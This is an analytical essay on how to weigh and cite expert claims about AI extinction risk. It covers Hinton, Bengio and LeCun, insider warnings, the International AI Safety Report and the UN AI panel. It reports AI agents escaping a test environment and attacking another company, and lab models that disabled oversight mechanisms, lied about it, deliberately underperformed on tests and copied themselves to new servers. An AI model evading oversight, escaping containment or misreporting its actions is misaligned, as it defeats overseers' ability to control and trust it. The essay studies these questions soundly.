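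Stop AI's second figure is that Hinton "is kind of fifty fifty" on "us surviving this". That is close to his own judgement in June 2024, but Stop AI doesn't mention that he usually gives the public a much lower number. PauseAI lists apparently the same remark as being about "good outcomes for humanity", which is different, since people could survive and still have a bad outcome. Stop AI also introduces both figures by saying the danger "might well be imminent", though "imminent" hardly fits a period of up to twenty years.

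An informed sceptic could accept the statement that Hinton's own estimate of the risk is above 50 percent, but that he gives 10 to 20 percent after allowing for other people's opinions.

### What Hinton and Bengio say now

Hinton gave no probability in his latest warning. In November 2026, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether AI might really exterminate humanity. He replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that," and added that people could still do a lot to prevent it (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). "Significant" could mean 10% or 50%, so his answer doesn't show that he has changed his mind.

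He has become more specific about timing. After briefing US senators in September, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In October he told the Guardian that people were creating "alien beings" and had "a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). These are deadlines for acting, so a campaigner who presented them as a prediction of extinction within two years would be misquoting him.

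Bengio's best-known estimate is from 2023, when he said he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He gave no time frame, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction. He also said he had been asking people for weeks to convince him not to worry, and that nobody had yet.

In 2026 Bengio has talked more about what AI systems have already done. Some concerns were "only theoretical until this year", he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. When asked whether researchers would solve the alignment problem before AI transforms society, he said, "I really don't know."

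That July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which gave Bengio a more dramatic example. In September, he told diplomats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that agents had cheated on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection. A week earlier, he had said that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is a weaker claim than saying people have lost control and have no clear way to regain it, because "losing" describes something still under way.

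| Who and when | Wording | Outcome | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio, 2023 | "around, like, 20 percent" | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Hinton, June 2024 | "more than 50%", or 10 to 20% allowing for others' opinions | "The existential threat" | None given |
| Hinton, 2024 | 50% | AI tries to take over the world | Five to twenty years |
| Hinton, December 2024 | "10% to 20%" | Human extinction | 30 years |
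| Bengio, September 2026 | "losing control" | People lose control of AI | Already under way |
| Hinton, November 2026 | "a significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity | None given |

### The third laureate

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, but the headline applied the phrase to extinction.

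LeCun considers those incidents "totally preventable" and blames bad engineering. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, but OpenAI's test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". He also distrusts many people who work on AI safety, because he thinks effective altruism has given them an agenda and made them paranoid. He has argued for years that a wish to dominate comes from human evolution and isn't part of intelligence, so engineers need not build it into a machine.

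Hinton's main argument, quoted in an MIT Sloan article, is that an AI that can set its own subgoals will "very quickly realize that getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any other goal. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, describes one of Hinton's examples, an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the air. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people is the best method, while a very intelligent one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. But Hinton thinks that present systems mainly pursue the goal they are given, and that even a benevolent superintelligence might often take control because that is how to get things done.

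LeCun's remark that the agents did what they were asked to do is therefore no answer to Hinton, who fears exactly that. OpenAI had told the agents to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and they found means that nobody had chosen for them. (Bengio told the Security Council that agents had acted "against instructions". He and LeCun may agree about the events and disagree about whether a task gives permission for everything that helps to complete it.)

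LeCun's point about test environments is stronger, because an AI that can't escape one can't take over. He and Hinton disagree about whether engineers can build an environment that contains a system much cleverer than they are. OpenAI's later disclosures don't settle this. Some of the hacks it revealed in September happened after it had added safeguards, which might mean that such agents are hard to contain or that OpenAI is bad at containing them.

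### Two out of three

A campaigner who cites Hinton and Bengio as "the godfathers of AI" but leaves out LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, presents a disagreement as a consensus. "Two of the three" is accurate and still impressive, but it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. If only 30% of researchers feared extinction and three were picked at random, there would be about a one in five chance that at least two of them feared it. The award committee did not pick at random, but it was rewarding work on neural networks, which is no guide to what the winners would later think about extinction.

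The winners of another Turing Award are similarly split. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton shared it for developing reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. Barto signed the 2023 extinction statement. Sutton said in the same year that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". ControlAI includes Sutton's remark in its collection of quotations, where it looks like one more warning, even though he was telling people not to be afraid.

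### How can a layperson choose between experts?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who knows too little to judge a question directly can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

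A layperson who can't check an argument's premises can still notice whether an expert answers the other side's objections. Hinton does somewhat better than LeCun here. He offers a mechanism that a layperson can follow, and considers the objection that a really intelligent system would understand what people meant. LeCun makes a proper argument about containment, but he also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" and "crazy", which isn't an argument. Hinton's mechanism may still be wrong, since an argument can be easy to follow because it leaves out the difficulties.

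Goldman warned against judging a claim just by how many experts agree with it. If a hundred followers believe whatever their guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion. Experts add weight only if they have to some extent made up their own minds. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent already includes the opinions of people he knows, so a protester who quotes it alongside his colleagues' estimates may be counting the colleagues twice. His figure of more than 50 percent better shows what he has worked out for himself, though the lower one may be the better estimate.

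People can also cite the number of signatories as support for a claim the signatories didn't make. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter, which Constantin also reported. The letter proposes a global organisation that would write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and keep a list of failures. The signatures show that many scientists are concerned about containment, but a scientist could sign without expecting human extinction.

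The three men are hard to rank by credentials. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize in Physics, and Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Kennedy asks why anyone wouldn't listen to a man who has devoted his life to understanding how AI works. People should listen to him, but his expertise, like that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, bears on some steps of the argument that AI could cause human extinction more than others. It helps him judge whether a system might develop aims its makers did not intend, but he knows no more than a historian or a general about whether an AI could defeat an army.

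Skill in building neural networks is thus different from skill in forecasting social catastrophe. But nobody else has a better-established ability to forecast catastrophe from AI, so a sceptic who dismisses Hinton for lacking the right expertise cannot refer protesters to anyone better qualified. Historians and generals know little about neural networks. Superforecasters have proven records on other subjects, but they badly underestimated AI's progress in the 2022 tournament.

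Conflicts of interest weaken Bengio's and LeCun's testimony more than Hinton's. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build trustworthy AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars. Governments that fear unsafe AI are more likely to fund such work. However, Bengio was already warning of catastrophe in 2023, about two years before he founded LawZero, so the money can't explain how his concern began. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun was raising $1 billion for his company in June 2026, and investors in an AI company would presumably prefer a calm public. He also held his opinion long before he needed the money. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no comparable venture, though his warnings have made him far more famous than his research did, and fame can also be a motive.

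Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, used this test against Hinton in September 2026, saying on a New York Times podcast that "all of his predictions have been wrong." He also called the 10 to 20 percent estimate "not grounded on science".

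Huang, who sells the chips on which AI companies train their models, was exaggerating, but Hinton has made some bad forecasts. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals still employ them. He has also underestimated AI's progress. Until about 2023 he thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and he later told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he expected, as Fortune reported. His greatest success was to keep working on neural networks for decades while most of his field dismissed them. LeCun and Bengio did the same, so that success gives a layperson no reason to trust one of the three over the others.

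Hinton told the Guardian that he was warning of a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His comparison illustrates why a fairly low probability can matter, but it isn't evidence that 10% is right. He also said that a few years ago people dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". That counts in his favour, although misbehaving agents are only an early step in the argument for extinction.

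A layperson can't tell from this whether Hinton or LeCun is right, but she doesn't have to pick one and ignore the other. Suppose she thinks LeCun is nine times as likely to be right as Hinton, and that the risk is zero if LeCun is right and 10% if Hinton is. Her own estimate should then be 1%, or 80 million expected deaths. LeCun's disagreement can make the risk negligible only for someone who is almost certain he is right. The same arithmetic would apply to an alarming estimate from someone with no expertise, so it depends on having some reason to take the worried expert seriously, and Hinton's and Bengio's credentials are reason enough.

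### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused them of gambling with people's lives. Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the posts' audience at 100 million. Axios soon reported over 110 million, and paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (13 September 2026) reported 169 million. A view on X means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several.

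Coxon also wrote that employees of these companies "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Like Foot, paddo shortened Hubinger's timeframe to "this decade", probably because Coxon's post had mentioned the end of the decade.

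Insiders know things that Hinton and Bengio don't, but that knowledge supports some of the insiders' claims more than others. Coxon was well placed to see how fast his employers were moving and how carefully they behaved. Hubinger is one of the few people who would know whether Anthropic had a plan for controlling superintelligence, so his admission that it had none is valuable. His estimate of over 10% is less valuable because, although he may have seen unreleased models, he has not seen a superintelligence and has to guess at the later steps like everyone else.

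Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, gave a more careful warning. He wrote that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Both predictions are conditional, and he was surer about the loss of control than about the deaths. In 2023 he estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI arriving and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment don't show this difference.

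### Admissions or advertising?

American courts accept some hearsay when the statement goes against the speaker's own interest, because people rarely invent things that damage themselves. Protesters can apply the same reasoning to insiders. A company that says its product might kill everyone invites regulation, lawsuits and public anger, so it presumably wouldn't say so unless it believed it.

In September, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or calculated "fear marketing", Axios reported. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and a warning that its product could end the world also suggests to investors that the product is very powerful. If the warnings are advertising, they aren't evidence of danger.

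Fear may well have helped sell Anthropic's shares. When the company went public in November, Kennedy remarked that its investors could not complain that Amodei hadn't warned them. Paul Kedrosky, a venture investor, told her that buying felt like catching "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before something worse happened. But even if fear attracted buyers, that doesn't prove the warnings were meant to do so. LeCun, who has no wish to defend Anthropic, called such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

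The dates of the quotations in ControlAI's collection also count against the marketing theory, at least as an explanation of how the warnings began. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei said in 2017, years before he co-founded Anthropic, that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. He put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25% in October 2023 and the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in September 2025, so he didn't raise his estimate sharply as the share sale approached. Hubinger co-wrote a paper in 2019, well before he worked at Anthropic, on how AI systems might acquire aims that their trainers never intended.

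Old quotations can mislead when they are given without their dates. Stop AI's 2025 press release claims that industry leaders are "actively saying" AI could end humanity. One of its undated examples is Altman's July 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but produce great companies in the meantime. The footnote links to the AI Impacts survey, so readers can't use it to find the date.

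Someone can sincerely hold a belief and still profit from repeating it, so the old quotations can't show why a company warned the public in a particular month. The speaker's admissions are more informative. An advertiser would say that AI is dangerous and that customers should trust his company to handle it. He would be unlikely to say that his company had no plan, as Hubinger did, or that it was acting irresponsibly, as Coxon did. Amodei's reply is harder to interpret. According to paddo, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. He might have done that because he was worried and thought his company safer than its rivals, or because he wanted to promote it.

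Anthropic's share prospectus should carry little weight either way. It acknowledges existential risks, as Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reported in November, but American companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares. Investors also find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about, so lawyers have good reason to include even risks they consider remote.

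LeCun has another explanation, that the insiders are sincere but wrong. Forlini mentions a Financial Times report that staff at several AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Such distress is good evidence that their warnings are sincere and not just advertising, but sincere people can frighten one another, especially if they work in the same few offices and belong to the same movement.

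Better evidence about motives may still emerge. It would help to know whether Coxon gave up valuable shares by leaving weeks before they could be sold, because that would mean speaking out cost him a lot of money. The timing of warnings could also be informative, but September's came after a serious hacking incident and before a share sale, so they are consistent with both marketing and admission. If the warnings stopped now that Anthropic has sold its shares, that would suggest they were marketing. Private messages and board papers, which sometimes become public through lawsuits, would be the most decisive evidence. If executives were marketing fear, their private estimates of the risk should be much lower than their public ones, and their publicity staff should have planned the warnings. If they were making an admission, they should sound at least as worried in private.

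## Is the International AI Safety Report a consensus assessment?

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent in AI to an IPCC report, but it is not a consensus assessment. More than a hundred experts helped to prepare the latest edition, but they did not have to agree with its findings, and its writers do not grade their confidence in each one. The report is still useful to protesters because people who fear extinction and people who doubt it both worked on the text, so neither side can easily reject its description of their disagreement.

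### Who wrote it

The report began at a summit on AI safety that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments wanted a shared summary of the science. Bengio has chaired the work since then. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026, using evidence available before December 2025.

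Just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a combined draft then went to an advisory panel, 24 senior advisers, civil society groups, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so a passage could be published despite a reviewer's objection. The figure of "over 100 experts" covers advisers and panel members as well as writers. Bengio and colleagues describe these 100 inconsistently, as providing guidance in the summary and as part of the writing team in the introduction. A campaigner can safely write that over 100 experts contributed to the report, but not that they wrote it.

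Governments played a small part. The edition names 29 countries that nominated someone to the advisory panel, along with the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations. The nominees gave only technical feedback. The report recommends no policies, and according to its disclaimer, the text may not represent the views of the chair, the contributors or the governments that supported the work. Protesters are therefore wrong to claim that 30 governments accept its findings.

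The United States is not on the list of countries, and Bengio and colleagues do not explain why. Its absence matters more politically than scientifically. American academics were among the writers and advisers, and the leading American AI companies reviewed the draft, but a campaigner lobbying Congress can't point to anyone the American government nominated.

The IPCC's conclusions carry more political weight and are more precise than the AI report's. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present, so a minister can't easily disown the text. Its authors also grade probability and confidence in defined terms, such as "likely". The AI report has neither line-by-line approval nor defined terms. No government delegation can weaken its sentences, which is an advantage, but no government has committed itself to them either. The lack of defined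 terms is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to quote the report. When its writers report that "some experts" consider a scenario implausible and "others" do not, readers can't tell whether the experts split evenly or 95 to 5.

### The section on loss of control

Bengio and colleagues count a scenario as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing could copy itself to other machines, whereas a customer service chatbot would not have that opportunity.

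Most of the evidence on ability came from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, researchers presented software to a model as its own, and the model copied it to a new server. But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. They also lost track of long tasks, although the length of the tasks they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

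A harmful tendency could arise because someone instructs a system to evade control, or because training gives it a goal that its makers did not intend. One experiment shows how an unintended goal can go unnoticed. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

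The International AI Safety Report concludes from this evidence that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, but that it is unclear whether today's abilities will grow into such a risk. Researchers have produced few detailed accounts of how a loss of control would happen, and nobody knows at what level of ability a system would become dangerous enough to justify compulsory safeguards. Several modest abilities might also combine in ways that separate tests of each one would miss.

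Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others consider catastrophe implausible because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

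The report's description of expert opinion on loss of control became slightly milder between the 2025 and 2026 editions. In 2025, some experts thought loss of control implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention. In 2026, the more worried experts consider it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because the consequences could be so severe, and the description no longer includes a group who thought it likely. This doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since the writers were summarising the literature and not polling a fixed group. A campaigner who quotes "likely" should still give the date of the edition it comes from.

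### A dilemma both sides can quote

The 2026 edition is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

Protesters can quote the danger of waiting, which suits their argument because conclusive evidence that AI can cause extinction would come too late to be of use. Opponents of regulation can quote the danger of acting early and add that nobody yet knows which rules would work. Both quotations would be accurate but leave out half of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe both dangers without ranking them. To rank them, a government has to judge how bad each mistake would be and how hard it would be to undo.

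The International AI Safety Report comes closest to taking a side on loss of control. It says that managing this risk could require "substantial advance preparation" despite the uncertainty, though that could mean paying for better tests rather than imposing restrictions. The report also warns that keeping AI out of critical systems such as power grids would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, while letting it in could increase the risk if safeguards proved inadequate.

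### Sceptics among the contributors

Hinton and Russell were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. So were Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the criticism of the 2023 extinction statement with Lazar and Howard, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author on a book about exaggerated claims for AI, helped write it. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center released the extinction statement, informally reviewed a draft.

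Advisers can dislike the finished report, so their names on it don't show what any of them believes about extinction. But sceptics who dismiss it as doomer propaganda have to explain why Narayanan and Kapoor worked on it, and protesters who think it understates the danger have to explain why Hinton and Russell did.

Anyone who doubts the report's neutrality will probably point to Bengio, who has publicly warned of catastrophe and has "ultimate responsibility" for the text. Mila, the research institute he founded, provides part of the secretariat, along with Britain's AI Security Institute. The 2026 edition also mentions AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals as a promising line of research, and his non-profit, LawZero, takes that approach.

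Bengio shares control of the content with the other writers, and outsiders review it. The text itself is more convincing evidence that he isn't using the report to campaign. He said in 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of catastrophe, yet the section on loss of control contains no such figure and gives the sceptics' arguments alongside those of the worried experts.

The choice of subjects is easier to criticise. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition drops them and concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The longest of its eight sections on particular risks, at eight pages, is about loss of control. Critics who complained in 2023 that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harm could make the same complaint about this edition.

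Bengio and colleagues answer that careful analysis is most useful where people know least, and that a new United Nations panel covers AI's broader effects. That division of labour is sensible, but it means that the amount of space the report gives to loss of control reflects a choice about scope. Protesters shouldn't cite it as evidence that experts consider loss of control the gravest risk.

### The UN panel

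The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed 40 experts from around the world, two of them American, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The panel is meant to record where scientists agree and disagree without prescribing policy, and the UN cannot approve or reject the panel's findings.

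A few weeks before the UN panel's first report, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argued that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific independence, and lose their authority if they fail to balance the two. The General Assembly appoints the UN panel, which gives it a stronger claim to legitimacy than the *International AI Safety Report* has. But no government has to accept the conclusions of either.

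The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) came closer to a consensus statement in its preliminary report of July 2026. Its members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings, though none has to endorse every point. They warn that the gap between AI's abilities and effective ways of managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, either because people misuse AI or fail to control it. They also find that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

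Protesters will prefer the UN panel's version of the evidence dilemma, which stresses that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. The panel's summary leaves out the danger of acting too early. The panel also writes that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting must ensure that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm", which is surprisingly strong for a body that is not supposed to prescribe policy. However, this is a single sentence in a passage about managing AI agents, and a campaigner who quotes it should mention the measures it refers to.

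When the report came out, Bengio went further than it did, saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The lack of a guarantee is not evidence of danger, since scientists can guarantee very little about any technology that does not exist yet. The report's own remark about guarantees is narrower and better supported. It concerns whether AI agents will violate their instructions, which some have already done.

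The second publication of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), is a brief on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. It reports that the agents communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and that no human directed the individual steps. The incident makes the *International AI Safety Report* partly out of date, because that report had described such behaviour mainly as something researchers saw in laboratories. The February finding about "current systems", which a sceptic might quote, is a judgement about the systems of 2025.

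Even so, the panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The summer's incident might meet that definition, but it does not meet the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people stopped the agents without extreme cost. Combining the panel's evidence with the other report's definition makes the incident sound much worse than it was.

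Critics object that the brief blames the machines for a company's mistakes. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. It also argues that existing law on corporate liability already gives governments enough reason to act, without a "scientifically contested" story about catastrophe. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) similarly objects that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it.

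These critics are right that companies should answer for what their agents do. But OpenAI could have both been careless and trained agents with goals it did not intend. The panel treats neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and unintended goals as the graver concern. Liability also works mainly by making companies pay after the harm is done, which helps when a computer system is hacked but not with extinction. The panel notes other difficulties in the brief, such as losses too large for one company to cover and the problem of proving what caused the harm.

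The panel reports that some experts find extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues complain that this apparently neutral position still serves to justify concern. They have a point, because the lack of an estimate is not evidence that the risk is large, but it is not evidence that the risk is small either. The panel warns against treating uncertainty as proof that AI will stay controllable.

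The two bodies overlap, so protesters who cite both are not citing fully independent sources. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel also cites that report as its source for the evidence dilemma, so their agreement on that point adds little. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

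### PauseAI's "scientific consensus"

In the month the new edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out, Joseph Miller of PauseAI claimed that there was a "scientific consensus" that superintelligent systems "could have catastrophic consequences". He added that this was not hyperbole.

If Miller used "could" to mean only that catastrophe is not impossible, nearly everyone would agree, but the claim would give people almost no information. Most listeners will take him to mean that scientists agree the danger is real and serious. The new edition recorded no such agreement about loss of control, and it reported that some experts consider catastrophic outcomes implausible.

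Some of those experts might not contradict Miller, because he was talking about superintelligent systems. Someone who believes that AI will never be able to escape human control can still accept that a superintelligence would be dangerous if it existed. But experts who trust monitoring to catch dangerous systems disagree with him, at least about loss of control. Miller had good grounds for saying that many leading scientists fear a catastrophe, but not for calling their view a consensus.

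Four months later, the UN panel gave Miller something better to cite. A protester can now say that 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly broadly agreed that AI may lead to catastrophic outcomes if safeguards do not keep pace. An informed sceptic could accept this as accurate. It differs slightly from Miller's claim because the panel included misuse by people and did not assume superintelligence.

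There is more agreement that loss of control deserves study. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research into AI safety. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as people from ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists assessing the risk of loss of control as one of the priorities.

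This is agreement that the risk is worth studying, which a campaigner could easily mistake for a consensus that loss of control is likely, especially given the title. Song and colleagues explain that the purpose of assessing a risk is to find out how severe and how likely the harm is, and they call measuring such risks an important open area of research. The participants had also come to a conference on AI safety, so they were probably more inclined than most AI researchers to think the risk worth studying.

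## Do the cited experts support a pause or a ban?

Some of the experts whom protesters cite want to halt the most dangerous AI work, but others who have given similar warnings don't. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have signed a call for a pause and another for a conditional ban on superintelligence, while Geoffrey Hinton has signed only the call for a ban. Demis Hassabis has said he would probably back a pause if the whole world joined, but Dario Amodei opposes one. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey were divided over whether slower progress would be good.

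### From a risk to a remedy

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has reason to support a pause only if she also thinks that a pause would reduce the danger and that the reduction is worth the drawbacks, such as a longer wait for new medicines. Two researchers who both put the chance of extinction at 5% can therefore disagree about a pause. One might expect a pause to cut the chance to 1%, because engineers would use the time to learn how to control AI. The other might expect a pause to raise it to 6%, because a less careful country would take the lead.

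Protest groups often skip these steps. Stop AI's July 2025 press release goes straight from its 19% figure and its quotations to the demand for a permanent ban. In the release for its London march, PauseAI quotes Joseph Miller saying that if companies don't know how to make AI safe, a pause is "the only sensible option". His claim of a "scientific consensus" about catastrophe comes in the next paragraph. A hurried reader could easily think that scientists agree on the pause, though Miller doesn't say so.

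### What researchers told AI Impacts about speed

In 2023 AI Impacts asked participants how fast AI would have to advance worldwide, during the following five years, for them to be "most optimistic for humanity's future". According to Grace and colleagues, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster" (the total is 101% because of rounding). In all, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. By including those who chose the current speed, a campaigner could truthfully say that 62% didn't want AI to speed up, and an AI company could say that 66% didn't want it to slow down.

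Participants had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removed the most common objection to a pause, that rivals would carry on. Even so, only about a third preferred slower progress.

AI Impacts did not ask about a pause or a ban, and these figures don't show how many respondents would have supported either. Someone who wanted a six-month pause might have chosen "somewhat slower" rather than "much slower", because six months is only a tenth of the five years in question. Others may have hoped for slower progress without wanting governments to enforce it.

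The "current speed" was also that of October 2023. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A researcher who was content with the pace of 2023 might want to slow down now. The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 is more recent and more helpful to protesters, because more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. But it groups those who would slow down with those who would stop, so it doesn't show how many want a pause either.

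Researchers agreed more about safety research. Of 1,329 participants in the 2023 survey, 70% thought society should give it a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Since 39% wanted faster progress, at least roughly one researcher in ten must have wanted both. Someone can support safety research while opposing any limit on AI companies, so a campaigner can't count the 70% as support for a pause.

Opponents of a pause can cite the 55% of participants who attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This result suggests that many researchers would distrust a policy based on public alarm. It doesn't show that these participants thought the risk was negligible, because people can worry about a real danger for bad reasons, and it was unclear which concerns the question covered.

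Participants also read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

### Letters that ask for something

Two open letters from the Future of Life Institute propose a remedy, which the 2023 extinction statement does not. The first, published in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not, although all three signed the extinction statement two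 months later.

The second is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and politicians from left and right. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. This mix of signatories shows broad political support, but most of them know no more about AI than the protesters do, so the total doesn't measure expert opinion.

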